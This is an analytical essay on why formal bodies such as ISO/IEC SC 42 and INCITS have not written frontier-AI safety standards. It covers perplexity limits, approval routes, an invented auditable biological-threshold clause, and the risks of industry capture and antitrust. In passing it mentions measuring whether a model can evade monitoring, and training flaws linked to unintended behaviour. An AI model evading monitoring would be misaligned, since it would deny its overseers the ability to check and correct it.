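Dividing by the number of characters would solve this problem, but developers also measure loss on different texts. Pachocki himself lists the difficulty of comparing developers as a weakness. Larsen, Lifland and Westover give his other three in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026): perplexity is detached from evaluations that people can act on, it misses advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. They think a third party could make developers comparable fairly easily by testing every company's models on the same data.

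Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

His main objection is that loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures he used for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from an index that Anthropic runs internally:

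| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make the number worse without making the model weaker. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never uses the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be highly capable. Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

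Kaplan would also track what a model can do after all its training, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published before the dispute, had proposed different measures: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The two lists have different purposes, but a committee looking for an accepted measure would find several candidates from one company alone.

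The dispute shows how hard it would be to write a capability limit into a standard today, but it cannot have caused the gap, which began years earlier. The two sides are also closer than they first appear. Both companies published data that developers normally keep secret, and both want shared measures. Larsen and colleagues would accept a perplexity limit, despite its faults, as part of a larger scheme.

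Unsettled science also does not explain why formal bodies have done so little with the settled parts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods, and calls for stronger incentives to use those methods. Ziosi and colleagues attribute only eight of their 39 open problems to a lack of scientific or technical consensus. Committees could also have written technical specifications, which are meant for unsettled subjects.

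### Slow procedures

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) calls formal processes "notoriously slow". An ISO standard can take three years, and Roberts and Ziosi report that attempts to include more people can slow the work further. Newcomers sometimes reopen questions on which a group had nearly agreed.

SC 42's own figures point the same way. It published eight documents in the year its plan covers. At that rate, finishing the 61 active projects would take

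61 / 8 ≈ 7.6 years

The rate should rise as newer projects mature, but the queue is long.

Slow procedures explain late standards much better than they explain missing projects. If SC 42 had started work on dangerous capabilities in 2023, the project would have been on its 2025 list, even if the text was unfinished. Slow procedures could still have discouraged people from proposing a project, especially if they expected the tests to be out of date by publication.

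### Who asked, and who could have asked

In Europe, the simplest explanation is that no one asked, since the Commission's request concerned only high-risk systems.

This explanation works less well for SC 42, which needs no legal mandate. It takes ideas from national bodies, its own working groups, partner organisations and public workshops. The OECD proposed the project on incident reports, and SC 42 adopted it. Any national body with a vote could have proposed one on dangerous capabilities, and China came close with TS 25568. Outsiders were also asking for such standards. In 2024, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* described standards as widely seen as a precondition for safe frontier AI.

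Most of the people asking for such standards were not on the committees, and interviews by Roberts and Ziosi help explain why. OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent because they had no tradition of taking part and little reason to learn how. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Links between standards bodies and safety institutes also appeared weak. The agenda for an AI Standards Hub event included "cross-fertilisation" between the AI safety and AI standards communities, which suggests that the organisers saw them as separate.

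Some of the relevant knowledge also stays inside the companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. It did this to avoid helping other developers. A volunteer on a standards committee would probably see much less than METR did.

Missing expertise can explain why standards contain no detailed tests for dangerous capabilities, but not why most of them do not name the risks. A committee does not need secret data to write that a model might help someone make a biological weapon, as the G7 governments did in 2023. Industry was also partly represented. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that some established technology companies had great influence and placed experts in several national committees at once. An employee of Alibaba, which develops its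 own large models, leads the work on TS 25568.

### Developers' preference for their own documents

Developers may have preferred documents they could change on their own. Anthropic revised its policy eight times in less than two years, more often than a standards committee would have allowed.

Roberts and Ziosi suggest an economic reason for the gap. Internet companies needed common standards because their products would not otherwise connect, but a language model works without an agreed safety standard. Such a standard mostly protects people other than the developer, and a company that helps to write one spends staff time on rules that may restrict it.

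Developers' recent statements seem to contradict this. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies are not left behind. The company had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at what it called a real competitive cost. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that developers had agreed under the White House Accords to establish standards and best practices.

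These statements came three years after the first frameworks, so they are weak evidence of what developers wanted in 2023. OpenAI's proposal would bring more coordination than before, but developers would still control the document. As Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt the common limits and commit not to cross them. OpenAI did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

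### The case for leaving the frontier to other bodies

In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (27 May 2025), Roberts and Ziosi go beyond explaining the gap and argue that formal bodies should not try to standardise the frontier at all. They base the argument on standards for fairness in language models, the subject of their 50 interviews.

They argue that formal bodies have good reputations, careful procedures and broad international membership, but that the procedures take time and suit technical questions better than questions of value. One interviewee gave the example of a US rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the most favoured group's. The interviewee said a standard built on that rule would be illegal to apply in Britain.

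AI standards also need more support than most. A factory can build a shipping container from the standard alone. A developer with a standard on model evaluation still needs the actual tests, which change too fast for a formal body to write. Roberts and Ziosi consider three ways to deal with this:

- **Replace the formal bodies.** Internet engineers did this when their own organisation, the Internet Engineering Task Force, succeeded where ISO had failed. Roberts and Ziosi reject the option for AI because companies have weaker incentives to write strict rules that protect outsiders. Formal bodies also have useful links to governments and certifiers.
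- **Speed them up.** ISO and IEC have fast-track procedures and can accept specifications that outside organisations have already written. Roberts and Ziosi think these routes would still be too slow, and that lighter scrutiny would make it easier for companies to capture the process.
- **Divide the work.** Formal bodies would write "trailing-edge" standards for established processes and management. Safety institutes and industry groups such as MLCommons, which builds benchmarks, would supply the "leading-edge" tests. Roberts and Ziosi favour this option.

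A comment on an earlier forum post, *How Technical Safety Standards Could Promote TAI Safety*, argued that standards usually spread industry leaders' best practices to everyone else and seldom change what the leaders do.

Fairness may be a misleading test case for frontier risks, though. Countries disagree about what counts as fair hiring, but few governments want novices to get help with pathogens. Roberts and Ziosi do not claim that their case represents all of AI governance. Their point about speed applies to frontier risks better than their point about values does.

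*Aiming for AI Interoperability* draws a different lesson from the history of the internet. It argues that the internet's protocols beat OSI, the formal bodies' rival design, because they were revised quickly, openly and repeatedly. It recommends that formal bodies adopt similar methods, since companies' own standards will otherwise become entrenched. This supports the option of speeding up, with public testing to guard against poor work.

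Dividing the work also weakens representation. The international network of safety institutes has ten members, while SC 42 has 49 voting members. Roberts and Ziosi found that poorer countries already struggle to be heard in formal bodies. They would have even less say over tests written by safety institutes, because they have no such institutes of their own.

Finally, the practices established enough to standardise change over time. Frontier developers have been testing whether their models can help with biological weapons since 2023, and many now use capability thresholds. The exact tests are still changing, but setting a threshold before testing is no longer new. By Roberts and Ziosi's criterion, a formal body could now reasonably standardise that practice. Ziosi's later work fits this view. In October 2025, Ziosi and colleagues looked for ways developers' frameworks and formal standards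 could strengthen each other.

### Agreement on names and agreement on limits

The best support for the claim that disagreement explains the gap is a general remark by the AI Standards Hub. The Hub explains that standards writers can agree worldwide on how to describe risks, but not on which risks or levels of risk are acceptable.

The invented companies Alder and Birch made opposite decisions about the same pathogen risk because their limits differed. A committee that set one limit for both would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and countries as well as companies may disagree about that. The EU code and ISO/IEC 42001 avoid this decision by letting each company set its own limits.

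Disagreement is a plausible reason why no formal standard sets a numerical limit on the help an AI model may give with pathogens, but it poorly explains why most standards don't mention pathogens at all. A committee could name the danger and require a test for it without agreeing on a limit, as happened with the EU code. The reason most committees haven't done so probably has more to do with who took part and what they proposed.

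## Turning developer frameworks into consensus standards

In 2026, two groups, one in the United States and one in SC 42, started work towards formal safety standards for advanced models. They can build on the developers' frameworks and the EU code. The hard part will be agreeing on thresholds, which each developer now sets for itself.

### The American project, INCITS 594202x

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS) to write standards. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), published on 16 June, invited companies, officials, academics and civil society to join a new project, INCITS 594202x, "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". The standard will be numbered INCITS 594, and "202x" is a placeholder for its future publication year.

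The project covers the most advanced general-purpose systems and the full risk management cycle. ANSI gives advanced cybersecurity and biological threats as example risks but doesn't mention loss of control. Rohit Israni, who chairs the INCITS committee on AI and runs CertientAI, did speak of "increasingly autonomous and capable systems". The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, supports the work.

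In late 2025, INCITS listed a vice chair from Google, a secretary from Accenture and an international representative from Microsoft alongside Israni. An older INCITS list of the committee's participants includes Nvidia, IBM and Intel, but also organisations that mainly use AI, such as John Deere and Kaiser Permanente. The people who answered the June call may come from a different mix of organisations.

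The draft agenda for a July conference, ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy through AI and Quantum* (2026), describes the framework as "newly approved". INCITS had almost certainly approved only the project, because six weeks earlier ANSI was still looking for people to write the text. The agenda also says the framework draws on the processes that leading developers have published. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, moderated a panel on it with speakers from NIST, Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley.

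According to ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026), a report on the conference, speakers discussed how capability thresholds and threat modelling could substitute for data that does not exist yet. They also discussed how to assess the conformity of systems that keep changing after assessment. The second topic suggests that some speakers want requirements an auditor can check, but a "framework" could still turn out to be guidance.

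### SC 42's study of AI safety

SC 42's project is at an earlier stage. In May 2026, Z/Yen reported that James Gealy of SaferAI was leading a new preliminary work item on the "safety of AI models, systems and applications". Gealy also edits Part 8 of the AI testing series and co-edits the European standard on AI risk management. He spent fifteen years testing and operating spacecraft at Northrop Grumman and Airbus.

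A preliminary work item is only a study, so SC 42 has not committed to writing anything. Experts from the national bodies can take part, as in other SC 42 work.

The title is much broader than the American one. A standard that broad would cover hospital scheduling software as well as frontier models, and it might deal with pathogens in one clause or leave them out. But the title does include models, which are what developers have to test for dangerous capabilities.

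The INCITS committee on AI also prepares the American position in SC 42. The people writing INCITS 594 can therefore influence how the United States votes on whatever comes out of Gealy's study, and could offer their own text as a starting point.

### Three routes to an international standard

The ordinary route is for a national body to submit a new work item proposal, which can include a complete draft. Under the rule ISO and IEC have long used, two-thirds of the P-members voting for or against must approve it. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five P-members must also promise experts. If 36 of the 49 P-members voted and the rest abstained, 24 votes in favor would be enough. Finding five countries with suitable experts could be harder, since few people outside the developers and safety institutes have tested whether a model can help with biological weapons.

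Gealy's study would probably take this route. ISO's proposal form has a box for turning a preliminary work item into an active project.

INCITS 594 could instead take the fast track. A national body can submit a finished standard to JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, which sends it straight to the enquiry ballot. This skips the proposal vote and the committee drafts, but the usual two-thirds and one-quarter voting thresholds still apply.

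The fast track can still take nearly two years. The industry body Ecma submitted Microsoft's Office file format in December 2006. The format failed its first ballot in September 2007, when only 17 of 32 P-members voted for it. After revisions, 24 of 32 supported it in March 2008, and ISO and IEC published it that November.

The third route is for publicly available specifications. An outside organisation first asks JTC 1 to approve it as a submitter, then sends its own specifications to the same kind of ballot. The World Wide Web Consortium used this route for its accessibility guidelines, which became ISO/IEC 40500 in 2012. The Frontier Model Forum could apply too, but JTC 1 looks at how open an applicant's procedures are, and the Forum's members are all developers. (Confusingly, ISO also publishes a type of interim document called a publicly available specification.)

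Under American rules, there should be some public warning before a standard is submitted internationally. NIST is also accredited to write American National Standards, and its procedures require the public notice of a proposed standard to state any intention to submit it to ISO, IEC or JTC 1 (NIST, 2025). ANSI's June announcement mentions no such plan for INCITS 594.

Drafting in a smaller group first is faster and can draw on more expertise, as Fort argued, but other countries would see the text only after the Americans had settled most of it.

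### When the standards could appear

| Result | Early estimate | Late estimate |
|---|---|---|
| INCITS 594 as an American standard | End of 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| INCITS 594 as an international standard, by fast track | End of 2028 | Mid-2031 |
| A standard from SC 42's study | Spring 2029 | End of 2032 |

These are rough estimates. The American dates allow one to two years for drafting, starting in June 2026, then six months to a year for public comment, objections and the vote. The fast track adds one to two years.

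The early date for SC 42 assumes that members approve a proposal in spring 2027, choose a technical specification, and finish it in two years. Two years is possible, since one SC 42 proposal planned 12 months from the committee draft to publication. The late date assumes that the study takes its full 24 months and that the project then takes its full 36 months plus the 12-month extension.

The later dates look more realistic for ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. The committee reports that it approves projects at the end of its plenary meetings, which it held twice in 2024, so a proposal that misses one may wait months for the next. Its workload has also grown. Its chair, Wael Diab, counted 35 active projects in 2024, and there were 61 by September 2025.

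### Two blueprints from outside the companies

Both projects can use texts that researchers wrote with standards in mind.

SaferAI later scored developers on criteria drawn from its February 2025 risk-management framework. Under the framework, a company first looks for risks, including through open-ended red teaming, and describes how each could lead to harm. It then decides how much risk it will tolerate and translates that into two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator measures the danger, for example through a score on a test of biological knowledge, and a key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the control indicator has to reach its own threshold.

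The framework places much of this work before the final training run, so the company has planned its limits and safeguards before it has an expensive model ready to release.

Berkeley's profile for general-purpose AI builds on NIST's risk management framework and ISO/IEC 23894. For each of the NIST framework's four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), it sets out what a developer of a large model should do, such as setting limits on unacceptable risk, bringing in red teams and using the results to decide whether to proceed. It is mainly for developers of the largest models, but companies that build products on those models can use parts of it.

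INCITS may find the Berkeley profile easier to adopt. ANSI's conference report stresses adding AI to the governance systems organisations already have, which is roughly what the profile does. Deepika Raman, one of the July panellists, is a fellow at the Berkeley centre that produced the profile. SaferAI's framework helps a committee more with thresholds because it connects each one to a tolerated level of risk. Since Gealy works for SaferAI, SC 42's study will probably consider the framework.

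### A biological threshold as an auditable clause

Anthropic's threshold for known biological weapons, a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain one and deploy it, is too vague to audit. An auditable version might look like this (the clause and its numbers are invented):

1. **Who acts.** An organization that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations shall complete this test before anyone outside the development team uses the model.
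2. **Test.** The organization shall recruit at least 200 people who have a science degree but have never worked with pathogens, and shall assign them at random to two equal groups. Both groups shall attempt the harmless substitute tasks that the designated test body supplies. Only one group shall use the model.
3. **Elicitation.** The organization shall switch off the model's safeguards, connect every tool that it offers to customers, and spend at least 20 working days improving the model's performance on separate practice tasks.
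4. **Result.** If the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the increase in success is 20 percentage points or more, the organization shall not release the model until a second trial, with the safeguards on, gives a result below that figure.
5. **Record.** The organization shall date its test plan before the trial starts. It shall keep the plan, the results and the name of the person who decided on release for ten years.

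The wording of the fourth item matters more than it may seem. Suppose 20% of the volunteers succeed without the model and 30% succeed with it. With n people in each group, the 95% interval for the increase is about

10 ± 1.96 × √(20 × 80/n + 30 × 70/n)

The table compares the clause with another plausible rule, under which the company acts only if the increase is statistically significant.

| People in each group | 95% interval | Act if the upper end is at least 20 | Act if the lower end is above 0 |
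|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2 to 22 points | Act | Carry on |
| 400 | 4 to 16 points | Carry on | Act |

Under the second rule, a company can pass by running a trial too small to detect an effect. The clause gives the company a reason to recruit more participants, because a small trial cannot rule out a large effect.

The redrafted clause measures only part of what Anthropic's threshold describes, because the volunteers work on harmless substitutes. A model could pass the trial and still help someone obtain a finished weapon.

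### Where a committee would agree and where it would split

| Part of the clause | Likely agreement | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The company that trains the model tests it | The compute limit, smaller biological models, and models a company uses only internally |
| Test | A comparison group and random assignment | Whether cheaper automated tests can replace volunteers |
| Elicitation | Switching off safeguards and recording the effort | A minimum number of days |
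| Result | Choosing a figure before the trial | The figure itself, and a ban on release |
| Record | Almost all of it | Who may see the details |

The 20-point figure would probably cause the longest argument. SaferAI's approach would derive it from the risk that society can tolerate. If T is the tolerated number of extra attacks a year, N the number of people who would try, and q the chance that the ability shown in the trial leads to a real attack, then the largest acceptable increase is

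u = T / (N × q)

Suppose the committee tolerates one extra attack in 5,000 years, expects ten people a year to try, and puts q at 1 in 10,000:

u = 0.0002 / (10 × 0.0001) = 0.2

or 20 points. If q were 1 in 1,000, the limit would be 2 points. Nobody can measure q, so members who want a stricter or looser clause could each defend their number.

In its comments on NIST's misuse guidance, GovAI argued that developers should not make release decisions by comparing estimated risk with a risk threshold, and that NIST should also allow for thresholds based on capabilities. The clause uses a capability threshold, so developers don't have to estimate q at every release. But the committee would still need a reason for choosing 20 points over 10 or 40, and Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks mostly leave such reasons implicit.

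If a committee couldn't agree on a figure, the most likely compromise would be to require each company to choose its own before the trial and publish its reasons. The standard would still specify the comparison group, the elicitation and the record, which is more than ISO/IEC 42001 does. But Birch, the invented company with lenient limits, could choose 60 points and release its model.

### The precedent of BS 7799

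Company practice has become an international standard before, in information security. In the early 1990s the British government worked with companies on a code of practice that drew heavily on Shell's internal security policy. BSI published it as BS 7799 in 1995 and added a second part in 1998, with requirements against which auditors could certify organizations. The first part became ISO/IEC 17799 in 2000 through a fast-track process, and the second became ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005.

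The certifiable part took seven years to become an international standard, by which time ten years had passed since the first British edition. OpenAI and other companies now rely on it.

But demand was stronger in that case, because a bank that shares its data with a supplier protects itself by asking for a security certificate. A pathogen clause mostly protects people who never buy anything from the developer. ISO/IEC 27001 also lets each organisation set its own criteria for acceptable risk, so its success is no precedent for fixing the 20-point figure, though it is a better one for the compromise.

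### Fixing weak practice in place

A standard based on developers' published processes could make those processes look better than they are. If INCITS combined the best practices of all 12 developers and added nothing, a certificate would cover only about half of what *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed.

That would still be three times the median score. A modest standard could help weaker companies a lot while giving stronger ones little reason to improve.

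The harm from a weak standard would depend on which laws and agreements relied on it. INCITS 594 would be a national standard, so the California clause on standards would apply to it. A company sued after a disaster could also point to its certificate as proof of reasonable care.

Auditors will also need criteria to audit against. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a joint commitment in September 2026 that provides for independent audits and a board-level committee to review reports on internal controls. The White House announced no enforcement mechanism. If auditors used INCITS 594 as their checklist, their audits would have the same gaps.

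The drafters can limit the damage by including some requirements that no developer meets yet and by setting an early revision date. Developers would probably resist such requirements, because they would not comply with their own standard when it was published.

### How much influence developers would have

The Frontier Model Forum is well prepared for this work. Its *Publications* lists briefs on biosafety thresholds, reporting tiers for biological evaluations and components of safety frameworks, and a technical report on third-party assessments. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Forum offered NIST its member firms' consensus as input to a draft standard on testing. The same consensus could now reach INCITS, and then SC 42 through the American delegation.

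This is partly good news, because a group without the developers' experience of testing might write a clause that no one can carry out.

Under ANSI's rules, no single interest should make up more than a third of the members of a group that writes a safety standard, or a majority of a group that writes any other standard. How INCITS classifies this project could therefore matter a lot, because a developer-led bloc with 45% of the seats would be well over the first limit but within the second.

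National bodies are also open to pressure during a fast-track ballot. Shortly before Sweden voted on Microsoft's file format in 2007, around 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the national committee. The committee voted yes, but the Swedish standards body annulled the result because one company had voted more than once. Frontier developers have at least as much money at stake as Microsoft did.

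### Keeping dangerous tests secret

The second item of the invented clause depends on a test body that keeps the tasks secret, because publishing them could invalidate the test or help an attacker.

Smartcard security already works this way. ISO/IEC 15408, the public standard behind the Common Criteria certification scheme, sets out how to evaluate a product's security. European certification bodies and laboratories keep a separate catalogue of smartcard attacks and share it only with approved participants. Card makers and other experts help keep it up to date.

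Within one country, a safety institute could hold the biological tasks. This is much harder internationally, because a Chinese developer is unlikely to give an unreleased model to an American institute, or an American developer to a Chinese one. SC 42 could require testing by any body that meets certain conditions, as ISO and IEC do for laboratories, but results from different countries would not be fully comparable.

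Outsiders can't judge a test when its method is secret as well as its tasks, as with the White House's unpublished testing framework. A public standard with secret tasks would at least let outsiders check the size of the trial, the comparison group and the rule for acting on the result.

### Whether open procedures lower the antitrust risk

Competitors who meet to discuss limits on their products take a legal risk. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement.

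Developers run less antitrust risk talking in a standards committee than in a private meeting of chief executives, because the committee's rules let outsiders join, object and appeal, and its drafts go out for public comment. American courts generally weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition instead of treating it as illegal in itself. A 2004 law confirms this approach for standards organisations and can spare them triple damages if they notify the government of their work. The European Commission's guidelines are similarly favourable to standards that are open to all, transparent and voluntary.

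But the 2004 law protects only the organisation, so INCITS could benefit from it but participating companies such as OpenAI and Google could not. Following a formal procedure also doesn't excuse abuse. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote down a proposal to allow plastic conduit. They won by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused them immunity from antitrust law, even though the association had followed its own rules.

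The antitrust risk depends largely on what the companies agree to. Common rules for recruiting volunteers or keeping records barely restrict competition. The fourth item of the invented clause goes further because it can delay a product, but the delay follows from a test result and ends when the safeguards work. A shared ceiling on capability, like the perplexity limit OpenAI proposed, would be harder to defend because the developers would be agreeing on how good their products may become. Moving that agreement into an INCITS committee would not remove the risk.
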